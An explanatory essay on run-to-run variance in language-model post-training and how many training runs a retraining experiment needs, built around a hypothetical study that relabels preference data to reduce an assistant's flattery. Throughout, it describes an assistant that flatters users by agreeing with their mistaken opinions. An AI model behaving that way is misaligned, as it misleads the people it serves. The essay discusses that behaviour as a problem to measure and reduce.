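# Run-to-run variance in post-training and the statistical power of retraining experiments

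## What a retraining experiment claims

A retraining experiment tests how training data affects a model's behaviour. A researcher changes the data, trains the model again and compares the new model with the old one. Researchers often use this method on language models, partly because the data that shapes how these models respond is small enough to edit by hand. But training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so training twice on identical data generally produces two different models. Some of the difference between the old and new models may therefore come from those random choices rather than from the change in data.

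### Post-training

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a huge quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text rather than answering questions, and post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completes a phrase about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then goes on to unrelated text about treaties and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers in two sentences and stops.

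Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Trainers show the model prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to respond similarly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

Trainers then collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to one prompt, and a labeller marks the better of the two. From many such pairs the trainers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the labellers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂:

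P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

How often labellers should prefer one response to the other depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the gap is zero, they should pick each response half the time, and if it is 1, they should pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

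Reinforcement learning follows. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so trainers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

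average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It pursues the same penalised objective, with the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the starting model's standing in for the reward.

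Current recipes have more stages than this. Lambert describes pipelines that add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and others that train nine or more specialist models and then distil them into one. The effect of a data change at one stage passes through every later stage before it reaches the finished model.

### The flattery experiment

Suppose a small academic group finds that its assistant flatters users by agreeing too often with their mistaken opinions. The group suspects the preference data is the cause, so it relabels the pairs in which the labeller rewarded agreement for its own sake and repeats the training. On 400 test prompts, the old model flattered the user 40% of the time and the new model did so 30% of the time. Many real papers report experiments like this one.

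A run is one complete execution of a training recipe, ending in one trained model. A seed is the number that initialises the random choices in a run. An arm consists of all the runs that share a recipe and a dataset. The relabelling is a data intervention, a deliberate change to the training data made to see how it affects the trained model. So the group's design has two arms, with one run in each.

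Y(D, s) is the flattery rate of a model trained on dataset D with random draws s. If D₀ is the original data and D₁ the relabelled data, the group measured Y(D₀, s₀) at 40% and Y(D₁, s₁) at 30%. Both the dataset and the draws changed between the two measurements, but the group meant to change only the dataset.

### Three claims from two numbers

The group could take its result to mean any of the following.

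- The checkpoint claim: this saved model flatters less than that one. Y(D₁, s₁) is lower than Y(D₀, s₀).
- The single-run claim: the relabelled data would have made this particular run flatter less, everything random about it staying as it was. Y(D₁, s₀) is lower than Y(D₀, s₀).
- The average claim: the relabelled data makes runs flatter less on average. The mean of Y(D₁, s) over all the draws s is lower than the mean of Y(D₀, s).

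The only worry for the checkpoint claim is evaluation noise, the error in measuring one fixed model. A standard deviation describes how far individual values typically lie from their mean. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, so it describes how far a measured percentage or average would typically land from the truth on repeated measurement. A rate of 40% on 400 prompts has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, a rate of 30% has one of about 2.3, and the difference between them has one of about 3.4 if the errors are independent. The observed gap of 10 points is about three times that. Chance in the choice of prompts would rarely produce a gap that large, so the checkpoint claim looks fairly safe, provided that the prompts are representative and the grading is accurate.

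If a group only needs to decide which of two models to release, it doesn't matter why one is better. Teams training a final model run several seeds and hope for a lucky one, since, as Lambert notes, a model that they train once and keep can benefit from being an outlier.

The average claim is also subject to noise from the spread of the true score across runs of one recipe. Call the standard deviation of that spread σ_run, and suppose it is 5 points. The difference between two runs on identical data would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points, or nearly 8 with evaluation noise included. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would appear in about one comparison in five with no data effect. If σ_run were 1 point, such a gap would appear in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. Whether a 10-point gap is weak or strong evidence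 therefore depends on σ_run, and the group can't estimate σ_run from one run per arm. A test with 40,000 prompts would reduce the standard error of the difference from 3.4 points to about 0.3, but it wouldn't reduce the 7 points from rerunning.

Published confidence intervals often support only the checkpoint claim. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), on models that link time series to language, is unusually explicit about this limit. Each training configuration ran once, from base seed 42, and the paper states that its intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". Treating such an interval as evidence about a training method confuses the checkpoint claim with the average claim. This error can be serious. In one experiment on reasoning in Greek, reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every data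 or recipe change.

Comparing only one run per arm can also be harmless, but it takes reruns to show whether it is. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes a data intervention on GPT-2, a small, older language model. Three arms amplified, attenuated or reversed the evidence for a grammatical preference, and a fourth left it unchanged as a control. Each arm had five seeds. The preference score shifted by an average of 0.73 in the amplified arm (standard deviation across seeds 0.07) and 0.03 in the control arm (standard deviation 0.03). That gap is so large relative to the variation between seeds that almost any single pair of runs from the two arms would have shown the correct direction of the effect.

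Readers need to check which quantity an error bar shows. The standard error of that 0.73 is the standard deviation divided by the square root of five, or about 0.03. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which compares two arms with three seeds each, states that its bars show the standard deviation across seeds. Standard-error bars for the same runs would be shorter by a factor of about 1.7, which would make the result look more convincing.

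### One run and the average run

The single-run claim sounds like a weaker version of the average claim, but it is a different question, and in one respect a harder one. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, draw the line clearly. Their subject is data attribution, the attempt to predict how a model would have behaved on different training data without actually retraining it. When training is random, the expected squared error of any such prediction splits into two parts:

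(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of outcomes across runs

A better method can shrink the first term, but nothing can shrink the second, because all those runs use the same dataset and it can't explain the differences between them. We can therefore use methods of this kind to answer questions about a training recipe, but not about a particular model trained with it.

Ilyas and Engstrom hold the random choices fixed, including the starting weights and the data order. This makes the variance term zero, so the outcome depends on the data alone. They then compute how the finished model responds to small changes in the weight of each training example. For random deletions of 1% of the data, their predictions had a rank correlation with the results of real retraining of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. Earlier methods scored about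 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Part of that gap reflects a better method, but such high scores are possible only because retraining on the same data now gives the same result every time.

The effect measured in one run doesn't establish the average effect, which is the mean of Y(D₁, s) − Y(D₀, s) over seeds s. Both arms of the GPT-2 experiment used the same five seeds, so the control score can be subtracted from the amplified score for each seed. The differences are 0.71, 0.67, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.62, with a mean of 0.70. The effect was similar across these five seeds, but results can differ much more between seeds in other experiments. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) identifies which cluster of training data matters most to an image generator's output for a given image, by removing clusters and retraining.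 Models trained with different seeds agreed on the top cluster only 25% of the time, against 8.33% for random selection, so the correct answer for one run was usually wrong for another.

Our flattery group tested the single-run claim only if it reused s₀ in the second arm. Researchers sometimes do this. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), which relies on large banks of retrained models, shares each seed across all the data subsets for its GPT-2 models but uses a fresh seed for every image classifier. Sharing a seed comes closer to comparing Y(D₁, s) with Y(D₀, s), but it doesn't guarantee identical draws, because some GPU operations vary from one execution to the next.

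Reinforcement learning makes the single-run claim ambiguous as well as difficult. The policy generates the responses it learns from, so relabelling preferences changes the reward model, then the policy, and then the policy's later training data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two counterfactuals, one in which the altered learner trains on the original run's later data and one in which it collects its own. Rege constructs a simple case in which the two effects have opposite signs, so the question of what the data did to this run may have no single answer until someone specifies the counterfactual. DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids this ambiguity because the policy doesn't affect the later data.

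### A dataset fixes a distribution of models

So far the typical claim has been about the mean, which leaves out a good deal. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models, which the dataset determines. The effect of removing a training example is then the change in that distribution. The paper defines several versions of this effect: the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

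Ranking training points by their effect on the mean prediction can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the distribution of predictions across retrained models. In a toy regression problem, the point whose removal moved the mean most was not the one whose removal changed the distribution most. Removing the second point shifted the mean only modestly, but the retrained models' predictions varied widely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose removal changed the variance of a small network's output a lot and its mean very little.

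For flattery, the difference could matter in practice. Suppose that on the original data eight runs in ten flatter 30% of the time and the other two flatter 80% of the time, for a mean of 40%. If relabelling prevents the bad runs, every run comes out at 30%. That lowers the mean by 10 points, which is valuable, but the typical run hasn't changed, and a comparison with one run per arm would pair two runs with the same true rate four times out of five. Alternatively, relabelling might leave the mean at 40% and only widen the spread, in which case the recipe is less dependable and the group got 30% by luck. The group can't distinguish either case from a plain shift of the mean with only two numbers.

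A retraining experiment can be seen as a test of whether two samples come from different distributions, and *f-INE* (2025) defines the influence of training data through such a hypothesis test. How good the test is depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Low power may explain some apparent failures of attribution methods. Several researchers had concluded that these methods can't predict the effect of removing one example from the training set. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the methods are often fine but the experiments used to check them are too noisy, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, and detecting the change takes many retrained models.

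Underspecification is the usual explanation for why the distribution would be wide even if every run fits the same data about equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data from the training distribution. Something arbitrary, such as the seed, then determines which one it returns. Across image recognition, medical imaging, language and health-record tasks, they found models that matched on the ordinary test but differed on tests of specific behaviours. Preference data could easily leave flattery underspecified in this way if few of the preferences depend on whether the assistant agrees with a mistaken user.

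Underspecification can also enter before post-training begins, and an average claim may not cover it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the pretraining seed, and then fine-tuned each on the same new task. The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the held-out kind of question ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less for most of the models they checked. This is a toy world, and the proportions may be quite different in a large assistant. But if a group reruns only post-training from the same base model, its average covers only the variation from post-training, and its claim applies only to that base model until someone repeats the experiment on another.

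## Where the noise comes from and how to separate it

Randomness in a post-training run has many sources. Most are deliberate, such as shuffling the data, but others come from the way GPUs do arithmetic. Evaluation adds noise from several sources of its own.

### The random choices in a run

The flattery group starts by training a reward model. Trainers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a new layer, the reward head, which produces the score. Pretraining has already set the other weights, but the reward head starts from random values.

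Small groups often train with low-rank adapters (LoRA) to save memory. They freeze the original weights and train pairs of small added matrices. Usually one matrix in each pair starts at zero and the other at random values. The model therefore behaves exactly like the original at first, whatever the seed, but the seed determines the random matrix, which limits the directions the first updates can take.

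The seed also sets the order of the examples. The model changes after every batch, so the effect of a preference pair depends on which pairs came before it. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how much these choices can matter in a competition entry trained with adapters. Changing the seed altered the adapter weights, data order and dropout, but not the set of training items. Two seeds got the same error score, 0.039, but disagreed on 17 test items. Seed variation also produced an apparent benefit from more data. With the seed used for the submission, the error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, but three fresh seeds had an average error of about 0.040 at every size.

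Reinforcement learning adds a source of noise that supervised training lacks, because the policy generates its own training responses by sampling tokens at random. Suppose one run samples a flattering response early and the reward model scores it highly. The update makes flattery more likely, so the policy samples more of it and receives more reward for it. Another run may not sample such a response until much later.

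Rerunning only the last stage doesn't capture the randomness of earlier stages. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% for three seeds of a late training stage, all started from one partly trained model. The paper notes that these figures don't measure variation in the full pipeline. The flattery group would face the same limit if it trained one reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it five times. All five policies would share that reward model's quirks, and averaging across the policies wouldn't remove them.

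### Differences in arithmetic

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits a long sum across many parallel units, and the order in which it adds the pieces depends on the software routine, the size of the matrices and the chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces the resulting numerical differences to two causes, the order of operations in software and hardware design. The specialised matrix units on Nvidia chips, for example, use internal formats that the common arithmetic standard doesn't specify. A single device usually repeats its results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026),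 but two generations of GPU aren't guaranteed to use the same routine.

A model server can also produce differences on one machine, because it groups requests into batches as they arrive and the batch size can affect the order of addition. For this reason, *Projected Distillation* (2026), a study of training models on hard problems, got slightly different scores when it repeated an evaluation, even though the model always picked its most probable token, which should make the scores identical.

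These tiny rounding differences can flip a near tie between two tokens, after which the rest of the response diverges. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on one model with 7 billion parameters, in which differences in batch size, GPU count and GPU generation together changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Reinforcement learning has an extra problem, because one program generates the responses and another computes their probabilities for the update. If the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, training optimises a slightly different objective from the one the researchers specified.

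Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so can slow computation. The same paper reports that one fix, making the order of addition independent of batch size, reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. It also notes that the training software for DeepSeek-V4 is now deterministic from end to end. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where a machine repeats its own run, from the stricter property that different kinds of processor get identical bits. It provides the stricter property for its own pretraining run, so outsiders can check any step on ordinary hardware.

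### How small differences grow

Two runs that differ only in the last digit of one weight often move further apart as training continues. Each update depends on the current weights, so slightly different models receive slightly different updates, which can increase the difference between them.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this process in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies and slightly altered the weights of one. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. They compared the results using the loss barrier, the rise in training loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A high barrier means the models have settled into separate solutions.

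For small image classifiers trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between two copies. The same change had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Rearranging the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies computed different functions. The gap between them didn't grow exponentially, although the simplest theory of chaotic systems predicts that it would.

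Post-training starts from a pretrained network, and Kwok and colleagues found such networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But the stability varied between tasks, and longer pretraining sometimes reduced it. When they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on two language-inference tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on school mathematics problems.

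A loss barrier doesn't measure behaviour, so these experiments can't be used to estimate how much flattery rates vary. They do explain why removing one source of randomness may barely reduce the variance. If training amplifies any small difference between runs, the source of the difference hardly matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reviews studies that disagree about whether starting weights or data order matter more. One of those studies found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as changing every source of randomness. Jordan replicated that result, although it depended on the length of training.

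### What a fixed seed does

With a fixed seed and deterministic software, a group can repeat its run exactly, which helps it find bugs and lets others check the work. But suppose σ_run is 4 points and seed 42 produces a model that flatters 4 points more than the recipe's average. Running seed 42 again gives the same model with the same excess, so the group still can't tell what the average is or how much runs vary.

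Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) similarly object in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* that treating exact reproduction as the goal limits the conclusions to one training configuration on one test set. They would rather let the sources of variation vary and measure what each contributes.

If both arms use the same seed and it shifts their scores in the same direction, some of the run-to-run variation cancels when we subtract one score from the other. With a correlation of ρ between paired runs, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ_run² to 2σ_run²(1 − ρ). But relabelling changes the updates as soon as training reaches the first relabelled pair, and the two runs may then drift apart like the copies in *The Butterfly Effect*. If they do, ρ could be close to zero, and the group would need several seeds to check.

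### Errors in measuring one model

A model's measured flattery rate can differ from its true rate because the test uses a limited set of prompts, the responses are sampled at random, and the judge makes mistakes.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the effect of prompts from the effect of sampled responses with a standard identity:

total variance = variance across prompts of the model's average score + average variance of the score on a given prompt

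Wang calls the part that comes from prompts data noise and the part that comes from sampling prediction noise. Suppose one model always flatters on 40% of prompts and never on the others, while another flatters on each prompt with probability 40%. With one response to each of 400 prompts, both measured rates have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Sampling ten responses per prompt reduces the second model's standard error to about 0.8 points. The first model's stays at 2.4 because repeating a prompt always gives the same result, so only new prompts can reduce the error.

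Comparing two models on the same prompts usually reduces the noise, since a prompt that elicits flattery from one model tends to elicit it from the other. Wang found that the variance of the paired difference was often about the same as the variance for a single model, whereas with independent sets of questions it would be twice as large. Combining pairing with repeated sampling reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it lowered the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so these figures may not apply to flattery.

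Some judge errors, however, don't average out. Suppose the judge misses 10% of flattering responses and wrongly flags 10% of the others. True rates of 40% and 30% would then be measured as 42% and 34%, so the measured effect would be 8 points instead of 10, however many prompts the group used. Errors that differed between arms would be worse. If relabelling made the assistant's flattery subtler and the judge missed it more often, the measured rate could fall even if the true rate didn't change. The group would need to check a sample of responses from both arms by hand.

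Evaluation noise alone can be large enough to mislead a field. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine existing models on mathematics tests, using 20 random seeds for each model. The seeds changed the sampled responses, but the models weren't retrained, so the experiment provides no information about σ_run.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy varied between seeds by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. One extra correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points. They describe variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but with 30 independently sampled answers a standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so the upper figure is probably a range. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.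 The gains reported for several recent training methods were within the range of scores that resampling alone produced for their common starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small.

### The variance of a difference between arms

We can now put the two kinds of noise into one formula. Suppose each arm has n runs and the group scores each run on m prompts. The difference between the two arms' average scores then has variance

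Var(difference) ≈ 2(σ_run² + σ_eval²/m) / n

where σ_eval is the standard deviation of the result on a single prompt. The 2 is there because both arms contribute noise. The number of prompts m divides only the evaluation part, while the number of runs n divides everything.

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, σ_eval² is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a rate of 40% and 0.21 at 30%. The average, 0.225, gives a σ_eval of about 47 points. If σ_run is 4 points, the standard errors for the flattery experiment are as follows.

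| Runs per arm | Prompts per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2.9 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, because run-to-run variation alone contributes 5.7 points. Five runs with 400 prompts each have half the standard error of one run with 4,000 and need half as many graded responses, but they require five times as much training. The group's observed 10-point fall is about 1.5 standard errors in its original design and would be about 3.4 with five runs per arm. How many runs are enough depends on the statistical power the group wants.

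The formula assumes that runs are independent, that both arms have the same σ_run and that the judge has no bias. It also assumes that each run gets its own random sample of prompts, with one response to each. In practice nearly everyone uses the same prompts for every run, which changes the evaluation part:

Var(difference) ≈ 2σ_run²/n + σ_D²/m + 2σ_r²/(nm)

Here σ_D is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the intervention's average effect on a prompt, and σ_r covers the remaining variation, such as from sampling responses and from how individual runs react to particular prompts. If a prompt raises flattery equally in both arms, its effect cancels out. But if relabelling works well on political opinions and poorly on opinions about films, the result depends on how many of each the 400 prompts contain, and more runs on the same prompts won't remove that dependence.

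Suppose half of σ_eval² comes from prompts, and the prompts' flattery rates have a correlation of 0.8 between the arms. With one run per arm, sharing the prompts lowers the standard error from 6.6 to 6.2 points. With 20 runs per arm, the standard error is 1.7 points with shared prompts and 1.5 with fresh prompts for every run. A group with few runs should therefore share prompts, but as the number of runs grows, it should also consider whether it has enough prompts.

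### When run variance is really test noise

The formula requires a value for σ_run. Jordan showed that the obvious estimate, the standard deviation of scores across several trained models, can greatly exaggerate the differences between the models.

Jordan trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and repeated the longest training schedule 60,000 times. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 percentage points, so their advantage came almost entirely from which images happened to be in the test.

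The explanation is that different runs make mistakes on different images, more or less independently. If ε_i is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong, independent errors would give the test score a variance across runs of

(1/m²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality, so Jordan estimates the true variance by subtraction:

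σ_run² ≈ [m/(m − 1)] × [variance of test scores across runs − (1/m²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)]

The resulting σ_run is 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the raw figure. Under these conditions, adding test images would reduce the noise as well as reruns would.

The flattery group should make the same correction. If σ_run is 4 points and each run has 2.4 points of independent evaluation noise, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Putting 4.7 into the variance formula as σ_run would count the evaluation noise twice.

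Jordan also found cases where run variance was real. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task, the larger model's standard deviation was 2.24 points before the correction and 2.08 after it. The smaller model's fell from 0.80 to 0.21. True differences between runs were also large after very short training, and on test images unlike the training images. For ImageNet classifiers, σ_run was 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 on a test made of sketches.

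Post-training has more in common with these exceptions than with the CIFAR-10 runs. Researchers fine-tune a large model, often briefly, and then test behaviours that the data may not fully specify. That is a reason to expect a real σ_run in the flattery experiment, though only reruns could confirm it.

Variance shares can mislead in the opposite direction. Hagmann and colleagues trained a news summarisation system with five seeds under each of six settings, then used a mixed-effects model to divide the variance in its scores among several sources. For one measure of word overlap with a reference summary, differences between articles accounted for 55.8% of the variance and seeds for 0.7%, a share they call negligible.

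But these are shares of the variance in a single summary's score, and researchers usually compare averages over a whole test set. With 10,000 articles, the noise from the choice of articles would fall from about 9.6 points to 0.1. The seed noise, which they estimate at about 1.1 points, wouldn't fall, so seeds would add about ten times as much noise as the choice of articles, despite their 0.7% share. The estimate rests on only five seeds, and 18 reruns of the older system varied by less than 0.2 points, so the 1.1 may be too high. Still, a small share of per-summary variance doesn't mean that seeds can be ignored.

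### Which error bar matters

Researchers disagree about whether the spread between training seeds is the right standard for judging a result. Wang thinks it isn't, because it is "an intuitive standard, but does not correspond to the statistical standard" of whether a difference would hold up on a new sample of questions. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seeds had produced equally good models, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher than that on the NQ test and lower on HellaSwag.

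*Projected Distillation* treats training seeds as the main source of uncertainty in any claim about a method. Three models trained on mathematics with the same recipe scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the MATH-500 test, while resampling the answers of one fixed model typically moved its score by about 0.6 points.

Most of this disagreement disappears once we separate error bars for a checkpoint from error bars for a recipe. Wang's test is right for claims about a checkpoint. A paired test on the same 500 questions would leave no doubt that the model that scored 31.1% is worse than the one that scored 74.9%. But both models came from the same recipe, so the recipe can't explain the difference. Similarly, in the NQ result, pairs trained on identical data differed significantly too often, so a group that used this test to detect data effects would get more false alarms than the 5% it expected.

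*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports both kinds of interval for the same models. The intervals based on test items show a small advantage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over a smaller one on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference text. The intervals based on training seeds show no reliable chrF++ difference between any of the models. Both results can be correct, because the test-item intervals apply to the saved models and the seed intervals apply to the training recipe.

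Seeds contribute somewhat more variation than test items, although the paper describes the two as similar in size. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.62 to 0.97 points. The 95% interval for one run is 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, but that width spans about four standard errors, so it implies a standard error of only about 0.4 to 0.5 points, which is the figure to compare with the standard deviation across seeds.

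Wang's objection still has some force for claims about recipes. When every run answers the same questions, the spread between seeds doesn't measure how the result would change with other questions. That variation is the σ_D²/m term in the shared-prompt formula, and a group that reports only seed spread omits it. To claim that relabelling reduces flattery in general, the group has to account for variation across both new runs and new prompts.

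When a recipe includes a selection step, the error bar has to cover that step too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trains 100 probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) with different seeds and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Its interval for probes therefore describes how the selected probe would change with another 100 seeds, while its interval for ordinary language models covers only the uncertainty from the limited size of the test set.

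Which source is larger depends on the experiment. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, measured both for a method that trains adapters. On 83 competition problems, the standard deviation was 0.3 points across three training runs and 0.2 to 0.8 points when resampling from fixed models. Run variation is hard to distinguish from evaluation noise here, but training lasted only about 13 updates, so the runs had little opportunity to diverge.

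A few reruns can also make a recipe look more stable than it is. *CARE* (2026), a study of post-training with evolving grading criteria, reports three retrained models that each won exactly 45.0% of comparisons on the same 300 prompts, yet the paper's main run won 47%. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the Greek study in which seed variation exceeded every data effect, three seeds gave an estimated σ_run of 4.4 points for accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the flattery group had only that interval, the standard error for its original design could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 points. The estimate also applies only to accuracy. The same three Greek models reasoned entirely in Greek every time, so a recipe can be unstable in one behaviour and steady in another, and the group would have to measure σ_run for flattery itself.

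## How much reward models differ when only the seed changes

In the flattery experiment, the relabelled preferences affect the policy only through the reward model. If two reward models trained on the same preferences favour different responses, they can push the policy towards different behaviour, even without the randomness that reinforcement learning adds. The spread of reward models' raw scores can be a misleading measure of how much the models differ.

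### Why raw scores mislead

Trainers fit a reward model by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it is

loss = log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

The difference in square brackets is the margin, and a larger margin gives a smaller loss. Now suppose we add a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x:

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

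Adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses to a prompt doesn't change the margin between them, so the loss stays the same. Each prompt can have its own constant, and the preference data can't determine any of them. Their values depend on arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting weights of the reward head.

Suppose one reward model gives a flattering reply a score of 2 and a candid reply a score of 1, while another gives them 7 and 6. The raw scores differ by 5 points, but both models have a margin of 1, so they make the same prediction about which reply labellers would prefer. They would also have the same effect on a policy. In best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest, both would keep the same reply. In reinforcement learning, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response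 a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

A constant multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels because the probabilities must add up to one.

It is therefore better to compare margins, rankings or chosen responses, none of which depends on C(x). Margins still depend on the scale of the scores. If all of one model's margins are twice another's, the two models rank responses identically and lead to the same best-of-n choices. But in reinforcement learning, doubling the margins has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting model. Comparing rankings or choices is thus enough for best-of-n, but margins are better for reinforcement learning.

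### Equal accuracy, different choices

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The pretraining seed set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

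The reward models covered three tasks. TL;DR models score summaries of Reddit posts, and Helpfulness models score an assistant's replies. Both are trained on preference pairs. XSum/NLI models predict whether a news summary is consistent with its source. They are trained on individually labelled examples, so their scores have no free additive constant.

The 25 models scored almost the same on ordinary validation data. At XL size, average accuracy was 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points.

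The models agreed much less when choosing the best of several responses. This table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16. Random picks would match about 6% of the time.

| Task and size | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| TL;DR, large | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| TL;DR, XL | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, base | 62.0% | 40.6% |
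| Helpfulness, large | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time in every row. Larger models were more accurate, but they didn't agree much more across pretraining seeds, and they agreed less when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

Reward models may pick different responses because the best few are nearly tied, so Eisenstein and colleagues also had the other reward models score each pick. With 64 summaries to choose from, an XL model gave its own pick an average score of 2.88. Models that differed only in fine-tuning seed gave the same pick 2.63, and models with another pretraining seed gave it 2.35. A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67. Most of the improvement over a random summary therefore remained when other models did the scoring, although each model overrated its own pick.

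### From equal accuracy to different policies

Two reward models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs could still disagree on as many as 57% of them if they never made the same mistake. Accuracy also measures only whether the right response in a pair gets the higher score. Picking the best of many responses depends on the order of the highest-scoring ones, where small differences matter more. On TL;DR, XL models with different pretraining seeds picked the same response 78% of the time when choosing from two, 40% from 16 and 26% from 64.

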